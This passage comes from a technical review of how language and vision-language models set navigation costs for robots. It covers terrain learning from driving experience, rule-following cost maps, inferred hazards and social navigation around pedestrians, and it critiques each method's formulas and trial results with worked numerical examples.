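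Elnoor and colleagues ran ten trials in each of four outdoor settings, using a legged Ghost Vision 60 in two settings and a wheeled Husky in the other two. They also ran the system without the driving examples, which leaves GPT-4o's zero-shot values uncorrected, and without the global planner. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Robot and ground | Full system | No driving examples | No global planner | CoNVOI |
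|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legged: concrete, dry and muddy grass | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Legged: concrete, dry grass, sand | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Wheeled: concrete, dry and muddy grass | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Wheeled: concrete, snow, muddy grass | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total of 40 | 38 | 26 | 30 | 26 |

The driving examples raised the total from 26 to 38, a large gain, although the difference in the first setting is a single trial. Without them, the system did no better overall than CoNVOI, which also uses a VLM but never revises its terrain estimates. The examples also shortened the routes. In the sand setting, they cut the robot's average path from 1.65 to 1.23 times the straight-line distance, partly because experience can also show that ground is better than it looks. CoNVOI took a long way round the sand, while the full system used its sinkage readings to find a way across.

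None of the four rival methods in these trials learned from driving, so we can't tell from the results whether a robot that learns from experience needs a VLM. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) presents COTRATE, a system that doesn't use a VLM. It computes terrain scores from the robot's motion sensors and uses them to train a visual network while the robot drives. A VLM should help most in the first few minutes, before the robot has collected many readings of its own.

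VLM-GroNav is also least protected from bad estimates during those minutes. Until the robot has stepped in mud, the prompt contains no example of it, and the robot has only the zero-shot value. In these trials, the robots first touched grass, sand or snow, which a robot can usually survive. In a deep bog, the first reading would come too late to help. Each robot measures only one property, so the legged robot does not directly measure slip and the wheeled robot does not directly measure sinkage. The system also needs accurate GPS to match the robot's position to the aerial image.

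### Comparisons from people

People can correct the scores without any driving. Schwaiger and colleagues use people's judgments of photographs to adapt the language-based scores described earlier, which came from their LLM-written rules. An annotator compares two marked spots, in the same image or in different images, and decides whether one is easier to cross or they are equal. The training set has 19,872 comparisons across 13,248 images, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are ties.

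The comparisons change 16 prototypes, each with a score and a direction, which is a list of numbers that represents a certain appearance. The score of a patch of ground is an average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by how closely the patch matches each direction. Training on the LLM's rules changes only the scores and one setting for the sharpness of the matching, while the directions stay fixed at the centres of groups of similar phrases. Training on photographs then adjusts the directions as well.

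Suppose an annotator has marked a trail as easier than a bush, and the system scores the trail 0.6 and the bush 0.4. The gap of 0.2 is 0.3 short of the required 0.5, so the penalty is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, and training pushes the scores apart. If the annotator had marked them as equal, the penalty would be 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and training would pull the scores together.

To find out how much data this takes, the team trained the system on sets that doubled in size from 2 to 8,192 images, and then on all 13,248. Every two images supply three comparisons, so the smallest set has 3. They ran each test five times, starting the system either from the language rules or from random values. With few images, starting from the rules clearly gave lower disagreement with people at two of the three thresholds for calling a pair equal. At the lowest threshold, 0.1, the results varied more from run to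 run. The advantage shrank as the data grew. With all the images and a threshold of 0.25, the system disagreed with people on 12.3 percent of pairs when it started from the rules and 12.8 percent when it started from random values. The team reports a curve but doesn't say how many comparisons are enough, which seems right, since that depends on how much error the robot can tolerate.

Comparisons from another dataset partly substituted for local ones. When the team trained on RUGD, which consists mostly of road-based scenes, and tested on the off-road photographs, disagreement at the same threshold was 19.9 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the language rules alone. The remaining gap suggests that a robot in a new kind of place would benefit from comparisons made there, though other differences between the datasets may explain some of it.

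But the annotators work from the same photographs as the model. If black ice looks like asphalt in those photographs, more comparisons will only increase the system's confidence that it is safe. The method could accept comparisons based on slip readings, and Schwaiger and colleagues list learning from robot experience as future work. They have not yet driven a robot with the adapted scores. When they used a separate tool to name the prototypes, it labeled one with a high score "ditch". The label may be wrong, and a few runs on real ground would be a good way to check.

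### Raising the cost after a collision

The methods so far revise the score of a type of ground, whereas *E2Map* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) revises the cost of a particular place after something bad happens there. Its map surrounds every occupied cell with a hill of cost. When a sensor or the simulator signals a collision, GPT-4o receives three images, from before, during and after the event, and describes what happened. Llama 3, an LLM, reads the description and rates the harm to the robot and the harm the robot caused, each out of three. The software uses the total to widen the hills around the object involved, without changing their height, and then plans a new route.

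In simulation, the team had the robot follow ten instructions in each of three situations: a new danger sign stood in the way, a person stepped out from behind a wall, or a door swung open. E2Map succeeded 9 times out of 10 in each situation. LM-Nav succeeded at most once in each, and VLMaps never did, although it had completed all ten instructions when nothing unexpected happened. E2Map's one failure in each situation may well be the collision that led it to update its costs. The other two systems had no way to remember a collision, so the comparison shows mainly that remembering one helps. A rule that widened the high-cost area by a fixed amount after every collision might have done as well without a language model, but the team didn't test one.

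E2Map updates its map only after a collision, which is acceptable when the robot hits a danger sign but much less so when it hits a person. When Kim and colleagues moved to a real conference room, they left out the swinging door because a collision might have damaged the robot or the door. The update also affects only the cells near the collision, so a robot that has hit one door will keep its distance there but pass the next door as closely as before. The update has no term that fades with time, so a robot that has hit a sign will keep avoiding the place after the sign is gone.

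### Before the first contact

On dangerous ground, a robot needs a correction before it drives on, and one way to get it is to ask a person. In *AnyTraverse* (Sahu, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a human operator supplies phrases such as "grass" and "water", each with a weight from −1 for impassable to 1 for fully passable. CLIPSeg measures how well each phrase matches every pixel. For each pixel, the software subtracts the best match from 1 to get an uncertainty, then averages this over the area just ahead of the robot. It calls the operator if the average is too high or if the whole scene looks unlike any it has stored. It then stores the operator's answer and reuses it in similar scenes.

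This would catch the pond from the previous section, because AnyTraverse doesn't use a softmax, which can hide poor matches. It could still miss a small object, because it averages uncertainty over an area. If the surroundings have an uncertainty of 0.2, an unknown object that fills 5 percent of the area raises the average only to 0.24. The size of the area matters too. When the team gave an all-terrain vehicle the smaller area meant for a four-legged robot, the vehicle detected a drum in its path too late to avoid it.

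In new places, the system needed the operator for about 15 percent of frames, and later for less than 5 percent. At one frame per second, that would be a question every 7 seconds at first and every 20 seconds or more later. Sahu and colleagues have not yet connected the system to a cost map or planner, so there is no evidence on whether the operator's answers would keep a robot safe. A more serious problem is that dangerous ground can match a phrase well. Black ice that looks like road matches "road", so the system would not ask the operator about it.

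A robot with an arm can touch the ground before it steps there. Ewen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *You've Got to Feel It To Believe It*, tested this with a legged robot on a patch of ice, which the vision software labelled as concrete or snow. In three trials the robot relied on that label, kept its normal gait, and fell every time. In three others it first rubbed the ice with its arm to measure the friction, and the software combined the reading with the visual estimate. Two readings, of 0.14 and 0.16, brought the estimate below 0.25, the limit at which the robot switched to a slow, stable gait, and it got across. In the last trial the arm was badly placed and measured 0.63, so the robot kept its normal gait and slipped.

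Six trials are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that a measurement can be wrong in the dangerous direction, so a careful robot might take two measurements before it steps. Each image also adds to the evidence for a label, and Ewen and colleagues warn that if the software has labelled ice as concrete throughout a long approach, the mistake will be hard to correct with a friction reading. On a frozen pond, rubbing the surface with an arm also doesn't show whether the ice will bear the robot's weight.

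## Turning written rules and spotted hazards into off-limits areas

A robot can't learn from touching the ground that a gardener wants it off the new lawn, or that a closed door ahead may open as it passes. The gardener can state a rule about the lawn, but probably nobody will mention the door, so a model has to infer that hazard from the image. Software can turn both the rule and the hazard into areas the robot avoids. The gardener can explain what the rule meant, but the hazard the model inferred may not exist.

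### From a sentence to a cost

Weerakoon, Elnoor and colleagues (2024), in *BehAV*, start from an instruction such as to go forward until a certain building, stay on the pavement, stop for stop signs and stay away from the grass. GPT-4 sorts the words into four lists. Two describe where to go: the movements and the landmarks. The other two contain the rules: actions such as "stay on" and "stop for", and the objects they apply to. A further query asks an LLM to rate each action from 0 to 1. All this happens once, before the robot sets off. As the robot moves, CLIPSeg estimates the probability $S_i$ that each pixel shows object $i$. The software multiplies this by the rating $p_i$ of the matching action and keeps the largest product:

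$$C(x,y) = \max_i \; p_i\, S_i(x,y)$$

The paper defines the rating $p_i$ inconsistently. It first calls $p_i$ the probability that an action is desirable, close to 1 for "stay on" and close to 0 for "stop", but when it introduces the cost, it calls $p_i$ the probability that the action is undesirable. Only the second definition fits the later equations. The planner minimises a weighted sum that includes this cost, so under the first definition the robot would steer away from the pavement it was told to stay on. The software also multiplies the robot's top speed by 1 − max *C* when the highest cost in view passes a threshold, so the first definition would make the robot slow down for pavements but not for stop signs.

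Even with the right sign, the speed formula rarely brings the robot to a complete stop. If "stop" has a rating of 1 and CLIPSeg is 90 percent sure of the sign, the top speed falls to a tenth of normal, so the robot could still drive slowly past it. In the equations, the LLM also rates only the actions, not the objects they apply to, so "avoid" would get the same rating for a puddle as for a cyclist.

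### A drain at the price of pavement

Suppose the LLM rates "stay away from", which applies to grass, at 0.9 and "stay on", which applies to pavement, at 0.1. The table shows the cost of three pixels, using invented matches.

| Pixel | Grass match | Pavement match | Largest product | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear grass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Clear pavement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
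| Open drain, not in the rules | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

With BehAV's largest product, the drain has the same cost as the pavement. If the drain matched each name at only 0.01, its cost would be 0.009, a tenth of the pavement's. A robot told only to stay on the pavement would therefore slightly favor leaving it, because anything not named in the rule has a lower cost. Seven of the nine instructions illustrated in the paper also name some ground to avoid, which partly hides the problem. As Cho and colleagues point out, BehAV's map covers only the objects named in the rules. BehAV also uses a lidar, which can detect an unlisted bench, but the map and the lidar would probably both miss wet cement.

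*From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) is the source of the weighted average. It multiplies each cost by its probability and adds the results, as CAT's terrain scores did. The table first scales the matches to sum to one, as an average requires. The drain then has a cost of 0.50, and the robot stays on the pavement. But this result depends on the drain matching both names equally. With matches of 0.2 for pavement and 0.05 for grass, its cost would be only 0.26. The pond in the earlier softmax example looked safe for the same reason.

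For things that the rules name, whether to add the products of probability and rating or take the largest one depends on what the probabilities mean. CLIPSeg can give the same pixel a match of 0.9 for both "grass" and "lawn". If both are rated 0.9, adding the products counts the grass twice and gives 1.62, while the maximum gives 0.81. If the probabilities are shares that sum to one, the maximum can be too low. For a pixel split evenly between grass and a flower bed, both rated 0.9, the maximum is only 0.45. The sum is 0.9, which is better because the robot should avoid the pixel whichever it is.

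### How well BehAV followed its rules

Weerakoon and colleagues ran a legged Ghost Vision 60 robot at least ten times in each of five outdoor settings. They counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal, avoided collisions and followed the rules. BehAV's success rates ranged from 70 to 90 percent and averaged 82. CoNVOI averaged 38 percent, and GA-Nav, which segments terrain into fixed classes, averaged 28. NoMaD averaged 18, and ViNT, a similar model trained on recorded drives, averaged 24.

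The gaps were widest in two settings where the robot had to respond to people, for example by stopping for a hand gesture. GA-Nav, ViNT and NoMaD scored zero in both because they can't take a new rule of this kind without retraining. CoNVOI scored 20 and 10 percent, which the team attributes to its slow responses. BehAV, by contrast, runs CLIPSeg on the robot and updates about nine times a second. On sand, grass and puddles, where the rules concerned only the ground, GA-Nav succeeded in 70 percent of runs and BehAV in 90 percent.

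BehAV's own planner accounts for part of its lead. With the same cost map but a standard local planner, its average success rate fell from 82 to 64 percent, still well above CoNVOI's. BehAV complied with the rules for 76 to 90 percent of the distance, depending on the setting, so in the worst setting the robot broke a rule for almost a quarter of its path. GA-Nav, which reads no rules, complied for 81 percent of the distance on the sand.

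Cho and colleagues treat the terrain-only version of their map as a camera-only counterpart to BehAV. The match is loose, because their VLM judges the whole scene and BehAV also has a lidar. The terrain-only version's lower success rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence about BehAV.

### Sides, speeds and permission to pass

A terrain cost, such as one for grass, can't express a rule about which side of a parked car to pass on. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to convert each instruction into an object and up to three properties: a side to pass on, a speed and whether the robot may cross the object. A segmentation model finds the object, and the system uses lidar points from several frames to draw a rectangular box around it on the map. It then stores each kind of rule in a separate layer.

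The side layer varies the cost across the width of the box. For "keep left", the cost rises from 0 at the left edge through about 127 in the middle to 255 at the right edge. An exponent α, set to 3, controls how sharply it rises within each half. A cell a quarter of the way in from the left edge has a cost of 15, compared with 100 for ordinary free ground. "Keep right" should be the mirror image, but the published formula applies the exponent from left to right in both cases. A cell a quarter of the way in from the right edge therefore has a cost of 111, which is higher than ordinary ground. With α at 1, the two rules would mirror each other. The robot did keep right in a demonstration, so either the program differs from the formula or the low-cost strip along the right edge was enough.

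Speed rules have a separate map, which the software reads only at the robot's current position, so they can slow the robot near a car but never change its route. The published value for "slow" is 0, the same as where no rule applies, so the program must distinguish the two in some other way.

The remaining property lets an instruction overrule the lidar. If the speaker says the robot may go through a curtain, the cells inside the curtain's box change from blocked to free. NORM-Nav takes this idea from Zhang and colleagues, who demonstrated a robot dog going through four kinds of curtain and two kinds of artificial grass but reported no success rates. In simulation, they also told the robot to go through an orange wooden wall that they had stipulated was passable. The software worked as intended, clearing part of the wall from the map and planning a path straight through it. But it never checks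 whether an object can give way. A mistaken permission is therefore more dangerous than a mistaken ban, because it removes an obstacle that the lidar has correctly detected.

Huo and colleagues compared the systems and InstructNav, which relies on landmarks, in simulation. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot reached the goal and obeyed every rule. A dash means they did not report a result for Zhang and colleagues' system on that task.

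| Task | NORM-Nav | BehAV | InstructNav | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a region | 90 | 60 | 50 | – |
| Avoid a region | 90 | 60 | 40 | – |
| Pass through a traversable obstacle | 80 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| All three together | 90 | 30 | 20 | – |

BehAV cannot treat an obstacle that its lidar detects as passable, so it was certain to fail the traversable-obstacle task, where it scored 0 percent, and likely to struggle with the combined task, where it scored 30 percent. NORM-Nav's results are a little odd, because it did better on all three tasks combined than on traversable obstacles alone. If failures on the separate tasks were independent, the combined success rate would be about 65 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). The paper doesn't report the number of runs, and a small number could easily produce this difference. The tests on a real robot were demonstrations. In one, the robot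 passed a manhole cover on the left as instructed, although the lidar had not registered the cover as an obstacle.

### Rules for a whole site

A robot's camera sees only its immediate surroundings, so the robot needs an overhead view to follow rules about a whole site. OVERSEEC, the satellite system by Rana and colleagues, has an LLM write a short program for each instruction. The program combines masks, each marking the pixels of one kind of ground, to express conditions that a single rating per object can't, such as preferring grass unless it borders a building. To give a baseball field a higher terrain cost than the grass around it, for example, the program first removes the field from the grass mask. CLIPSeg matches thin features such as roads more weakly than broad ones such as fields, so the software sets the match threshold at 0.4 for thin features and 0.8 for broad ones.

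To test whether OVERSEEC's routes changed correctly with the wording of an instruction, three people drew routes for each instruction. When the instruction was to avoid an electricity tower, OVERSEEC's route was on average 16 pixels, or about 1.6 metres, from the nearest route drawn for that instruction, but 173 pixels from the routes drawn for an instruction that allowed passing under the tower. The match was looser on a map with a river, where the average distance was 164 pixels when the river was off limits and 152 when the instruction described it as dry.

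OVERSEEC reserves its highest cost for unmatched ground, so it would treat the open drain far more cautiously than BehAV. But a shadow could give part of a good road the same cost, and Rana and colleagues list shadows among the system's weaknesses. An operator can inspect the map and reword the instruction before the robot leaves. However, the costs run from 0 to 1 and the paper describes no blocked cells, so even a river the user has ruled out seems to get only a soft cost.

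### Hazards that nobody mentioned

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Language as Cost*, ask GPT-4o to look for trouble without being given a rule. About every four seconds, it describes the camera image, reasons about what could go wrong and lists the dangerous objects. GPT-4o mini then gives each one an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3. After a segmentation model has found the objects and a depth camera has placed them on the map, the software surrounds each of their cells with a hill of cost. At distance *d* from a cell with score *a*, the cost is

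$$\frac{a}{3}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma_0 \ln\frac{a}{T}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is a starting width and *T* is a setting that controls the spread. Where hills overlap, the software keeps the highest cost. Real obstacles cost 1, which means impassable.

The score affects both the height and the width of the hill, so its effect grows quickly. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 metres and *T* is 0.5, the cost one metre away is 0.005 for a score of 1, 0.24 for a score of 2 and 0.54 for a score of 3. The score also determines whether the robot may cross the hazard. A score of 3 gives the hazard's own cells a cost of 1, the same as a wall, while a score of 2 gives them 0.67. If a wet floor spans a corridor, the difference between a 2 and a 3 on this three-point scale determines whether the robot has a high-cost route or no route. The keep-out zones in NAVPATCH also depend on a model being right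 about where the danger is.

In a simulated room, the team tested a newly placed danger sign, a door that swung open as the robot approached, and a chair that moved back as its occupant stood up. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all ten runs of each scenario. A planner with only a depth-based map also avoided the sign every time, so the language model added nothing in that scenario, but the planner failed every run with the door or the chair. E2Map, which raises costs after a collision, succeeded in nine of ten runs in each scenario. Inferring the hazard in advance therefore prevented one collision per scenario, which is important if the robot could hit a person.

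The tests didn't measure the effect of false alarms, because the door and chair scenarios were built around hazards that do occur, whereas most closed doors stay closed while a robot passes. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that trips may take slightly longer when there is no hazard, but they give no figures. They also built maps of real places from recorded data, but didn't have a robot navigate with them. These maps showed higher costs near a closed door, a seated person, a lift and a patch of snow.

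*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) presents ROAM, a system that guided a real robot using inferred hazards. In an earlier design, the user has to write down where to stay and what to avoid in every new scene. To avoid this, ROAM uses a VLM that identifies the items in view and gives each a risk value, among other scores. On a 10.1-kilometre mountain route near Zermatt, the legged robot walked without human help for 96.7 percent of the time. On a lakeside trail, it stayed out of private pastures that it could safely have crossed, although an operator had to halt it once at the water's edge.

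Both major interventions near Zermatt happened at construction zones. In one, the VLM identified a fence across the path, but the segmentation model failed to mark it correctly and the robot walked into it. In the other, the planned route led towards the construction area, and the segmentation model couldn't separate the path from the rough ground. A stricter penalty for fences would not have prevented the first incident, because the software can only apply that penalty to pixels marked as fence.

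### When a rule should block the way

One way to choose between a soft cost and a hard exclusion is to estimate how much harm the robot risks. If a hazard is real with probability *q*, and hitting it would be as bad as driving *H* extra cells, a fair soft cost is *qH*. An inferred wet patch with *q* at 0.3 and *H* at 50 would have a soft cost of 15, so the robot should cross it if the detour adds more than 15 cells. A staircase with *q* at 0.9 and *H* at 10,000 would have a soft cost of 9,000, which is more than any detour in the park. Excluding the staircase gives the same route without requiring anyone to justify an exact cost.

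Making an area off-limits also requires that the robot can safely stop and wait, since it may have no other route. Inferred hazards should therefore usually have soft costs, unless the possible harm is severe. The wording of a stated rule is an unreliable guide to whether the speaker wants a strict ban. The RECAST robot was told never to step onto the bumpy grass, and it was right to stop if the speaker meant that literally. But many people who say "never" would still rather have the robot take two steps on the grass than stand in the way.

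Sakano and colleagues would have the operator settle this in advance by sorting rules into hard constraints and soft preferences. A preference for flying a drone over grass instead of a pavement goes into the cost map. Hard rules become formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Two examples are

$$G\,(\text{distance} \ge 1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G\,(\text{over pavement} \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\ \text{not over pavement})$$

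*G* means "always" and $F_{[0,5]}$ means "at some point in the next 5 seconds". The distance formula keeps the drone at least a metre from obstacles. The pavement formula lets the drone cross a pavement but requires it to leave within 5 seconds. Blocking cells on a map can't express this, because the same cell is allowed after 4 seconds and forbidden after 6.

The logic also gives each route a margin, set by its worst case. If the rule requires 1 metre of clearance and the drone passes three obstacles at 2.5, 1.4 and 0.8 metres, the margin is −0.2 metres. Software would reject that route, try to repair the stretch that breaks the rule and, if no repair works, plan again from the drone's current position. It would check the same formulas in flight and replan after a violation, which may be too late to prevent a collision. When the battery is low, the operator could switch to stricter rules,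 with a clearance of 2 metres and a limit of 3 seconds over the pavement.

The paper calls clearance a hard rule, but its cost map only gives obstacles a very high cost, so a separate check on each route has to reject those that violate the rule. That check uses the same camera-based view of the scene, so if the segmentation model misses a tree, a route through it could pass both stages.

Nobody has yet tested this architecture as a whole. Sakano and colleagues translate the rules by hand and assume the translations are correct. They are still writing the simulation software, and tests on a legged robot and a drone are future work. Some parts already exist, including CLIPSeg and methods that use temporal logic to adjust a robot's commands.

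*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system that enforces spoken or written rules as constraints, tested in simulation and on hardware. For each rule, an LLM fills in a short form with an object, a distance and speed limits. It is instructed to ask for clarification when rules are ambiguous or conflict. "Be quiet around the bed" becomes a requirement that the robot be either far enough from the bed or slow enough. Before a command reaches the motors, the software simulates short sequences of movements and finds the smallest safety margin along each. If the planner's command keeps a large enough margin, the software lets it through. Otherwise, it substitutes the safest movement it has found.

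This is closer to a hard exclusion than a high cost is, because the robot can't break the rule in exchange for a shorter route. It still has no formal guarantee, since the software samples only some possible movements and looks only a short way ahead. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proposes training a single filter in advance that adapts to each new instruction, which would avoid replanning for every rule. Feng and colleagues also assume the surroundings are static, so their method doesn't cover a door that swings open as the robot passes.

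## Computing a cost for social conduct around pedestrians

A pedestrian can speed up, stop, step aside or wave the robot through, often in response to what the robot is doing. An off-limits area around the person helps prevent a collision, but it can't make the robot slow down, wait at a doorway or pass on the side that people expect. Engineers have therefore tried to turn a vision-language model's judgment of good conduct into a cost. VLM-Social-Nav applies this cost to the robot's movements. G2-Nav, a system from July 2026, adds it to the map as a hill around each person, and the height of the hill depends on a score from the model.

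### From a short answer to a cost

Song and colleagues built VLM-Social-Nav on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot with a lidar and a camera. YOLO, a fast object detector, checks the camera images for people, gestures and doors. While it finds none, the social cost is zero and the robot drives with a standard local planner. When it finds one, the software sends the image to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The prompt includes the robot's current heading and speed and asks how the robot should navigate around the person. GPT-4V must choose one of three directions (left, straight or right) and one of four speeds (slow down, speed up, constant or stop). Limiting it to these 12 possible answers helps keep the reply time to 2 or 3 seconds, during which the person keeps walking.

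The software translates the answer into a target speed $v_h$ and a target turning rate $\omega_h$. The target speed is the current speed plus or minus a fixed step, and the target turning rate depends on the direction. For each movement the planner is considering, with speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, the social cost is

$$C_{\text{social}} = w_l\,|v - v_h| + w_a\,|\omega - \omega_h|$$

where an engineer sets the weights $w_l$ and $w_a$. Song and colleagues define good conduct as what a person would do under the same social conventions, so the cost measures how far a movement departs from that. GPT-4V's answer stands in for the person.

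Suppose the robot is driving straight at 0.28 metres per second and GPT-4V answers "right" and "slow down". With invented step sizes of 0.1 metres per second and 0.4 radians per second, the target becomes a speed of 0.18 metres per second and a turning rate of −0.4 radians per second, where negative means right. Both weights are 1.

| Movement | Speed (m/s) | Turning rate (rad/s) | Speed difference | Turning difference | Social cost |
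|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and turn right | 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Carry on straight | 0.28 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Turn left | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The planner multiplies this social cost by γ and adds it to the costs for the goal and for obstacles. Suppose that those other two costs add up to 0.30 less for driving straight than for turning right. With γ at 1, the social cost is 0.38 lower for turning right, so the robot turns. With γ at 0.5, that difference is only 0.19, so the robot drives straight, although GPT-4V gave the same answer. The two movements tie when γ is about 0.79.

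Oddly, stopping has a higher cost than continuing at full speed, because the formula penalises being too slow as much as being too fast. Different weights wouldn't change the order, since the two movements have the same turning difference and stopping has the larger speed difference. An engineer could fix this by removing the penalty for speeds below the target, but the robot might then move too slowly.

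The social term also leaves out the robot's distance from the person. Once the answer has arrived, driving straight on has the same social cost whether the person is 1 metre away or 5, so the obstacle term has to keep them apart. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) gives a general formula for planners in which one term penalises conduct that doesn't suit the situation and another penalises departures from what a VLM recommended. The survey cites VLM-Social-Nav for the second term. A separate hard constraint sets a minimum distance from each person's predicted position.

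Cai and colleagues call a VLM in this role an evaluator, because the planner still chooses the movement. Song and colleagues chose this arrangement for safety, warning that VLMs make mistakes and should not navigate alone. When the VLM's answer enters as a soft cost, the obstacle term can outweigh it if it is bad, but also if it is good.

### Where the improvement came from

Song and colleagues tested the robot indoors in four scenarios, with seven participants in each. Every participant met each method three times, giving 21 runs per method and scenario. The main comparison was with the same local planner, the dynamic window approach, using only lidar and no social term. The table gives the number of runs out of 21 and the participants' average rating of the robot's conduct on a five-point scale.

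| Scenario | Successes, planner alone | Successes, VLM-Social-Nav | Collisions, planner alone | Collisions, VLM-Social-Nav | Rating, planner alone | Rating, VLM-Social-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 21 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Meeting head-on, person signals stop | 0 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Crossing paths | 19 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 21 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 3.59 | 4.04 |

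The paper's headline result is that the average success rate rose by 27.38 percentage points. The gesture scenario accounts for 25 of them. Success there meant reacting to a hand signal, which a planner with only a lidar can't recognise, so that planner was certain to score zero. The other 2.38 points come from two runs in the crossing scenario.

Collisions are better evidence than success rates, because a robot could collide and still reach its goal. Collisions fell from 22 in 84 runs to 6, with a drop in every scenario. These counts include occasions when a researcher intervened to prevent a collision. In the head-on scenario, the standard planner succeeded in all 21 runs but collided in 6 of them. Most of its collisions across all scenarios happened when it got in a person's way, for example by crossing in front of them, which a social cost should discourage.

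The ratings favour VLM-Social-Nav throughout, although the gap is only 0.32 in the head-on scenario. In the doorway scenario, VLM-Social-Nav stopped completely in front of the door as a courtesy, while the standard planner often froze because it found no path, and participants can't easily tell the two apart. A third method, which imitated recorded drives by human operators, did no better than the standard planner on any measure in any scenario.

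### What the designers wrote themselves

VLM-Social-Nav's prompt to GPT-4V includes the rules "Move to the right when passing by a person" and "Do not obstruct others' paths". When the robot met someone head-on, it mostly passed on the right, while the standard planner went to either side. That shows GPT-4V could apply the rule to an image, but the designers supplied the rule and would have to change it in a country where people keep left. Song and colleagues write that GPT-4V navigates proficiently without such guidelines and better with them, but they report no trials without them, so we can't tell how much of the behavior comes from the model's common sense and how much from the designers'.

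Passing on a chosen side doesn't require a language model. Kirby and colleagues' hand-written costs already favoured the right, and the ROS Wiki's *Social Navigation Layers* describes a ready-made layer that does this. In the gesture scenario, YOLO already detects gestures, and the only gesture in the trials meant stop, so a rule that halted the robot whenever YOLO detected one might have worked just as well. A fair test would compare the VLM with the standard planner after adding both rules to the planner.

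Asking a VLM is easier to justify where nobody has written a rule. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of VLM-Social-Nav on Spot, a legged robot, with three trials in each of four new scenarios. In one, a person stood on a ladder wiping a glass wall. Neither of the two rules above covers ladders, but the robot spent an average of 0.7 seconds in the area where the person might fall, compared with 12.3 seconds for ViNT, which learned from recorded drives.

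The robot did worse among several people. When two people walked along talking and a third walked alone, it stopped and rotated in front of one of them, spent an average of 5 seconds within 25 centimetres of somebody, and did not reach its goal within the 90-second limit. At a queue for a vending machine, it kept turning right until it was stuck in front of an obstacle. Fang and colleagues blame the question, which asks only for the next movement. Each "turn right" can be a sensible answer on its own, even if the repeated turns don't get the robot to its goal.

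They supported this with a small experiment in which their own system's VLM, which normally chooses among whole paths, saw only the first 1.2 metres of each. Its choices then matched VLM-Social-Nav's in 33 of 37 snapshots, so the short view probably explains more of the problem than the choice of model. Song and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem, noting that "left" and "right" may be too crude when several groups are present.

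Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) also had trouble with VLM-Social-Nav. In *GSON*, they excluded it and several similar systems from their comparison because the code was not public and their own versions had performed unreliably in pilot tests. The two teams' reports are weak evidence, since both teams were promoting a rival system and had to rebuild VLM-Social-Nav from its description. The teams also share a member, Anxing Xiao.

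GSON uses the model for a narrower task, identifying which people belong to the same group. The software then fits an ellipse around each group and plans a path that avoids it. On 100 scenes, GPT-4o's groupings matched the human labels or only left somebody out in 86.6 percent of tests, while software that grouped people by distance alone was accurate in at most 14.8 percent. Lidar can't identify these groups because people in a queue can stand far apart and strangers can stand close together.

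But GSON avoids every group equally. Luo and colleagues point out that passing through a queue may be more acceptable than interrupting a conversation, and suggest that a model could assign different costs to different kinds of interaction. Such a cost is usually added to the map as a hill, an area where the cost rises to a peak.

### A hill that points forward

Lu's hills of cost were round, which suits a person who is standing still. For someone who is walking, the space in front matters more than the space behind, so the ROS Wiki describes another layer that stretches the hill in the direction of motion. Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, gives exact dimensions for a hill of this kind. At a distance $d_\parallel$ along the person's direction of travel and $d_\perp$ to the side, the cost is

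$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{d_\parallel}{\sigma_\parallel}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_\perp}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

The sideways spread $\sigma_\perp$ is 0.6 metres. The forward spread $\sigma_\parallel$ is 1.2 metres plus half the person's speed in metres per second, and behind the person it drops to 0.5 metres. For someone walking at 1 metre per second, the cost is 0.84 one metre ahead, 0.25 one metre to the side and 0.14 one metre behind. A planner that adds up these costs will usually pass behind the person, without any query to a VLM. The software also moves each hill along the person's predicted path for the next 4 seconds.

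In 300 simulated runs, a robot using these hills never hit anyone. A planner that treated people as fixed points collided in 22 percent of runs in the sparsest crowd and 82 percent in the densest. The simulation favored the method because the software took exact positions from the simulator and predicted people's movements with the same straight lines and circles that the simulated people followed. The robot was also so cautious that it ran out of time in 59 percent of runs in the densest crowd.

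A hand-written hill of cost around each pedestrian handles much of collision avoidance, but it doesn't distinguish a bystander from a worker swinging a tool, which a VLM might be able to do.

### Scores from −1 to 5

Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, use a VLM to set the height of each hill. Other models first detect the objects in view, and the software estimates their positions and speeds from the camera and lidar. The VLM receives this list with three camera images taken a second apart. It chooses the ground on which the robot may drive, then gives each object a score:

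- 0 means the robot can ignore the object.
- 1 to 5 mean it should avoid the object, with 5 for a serious danger.
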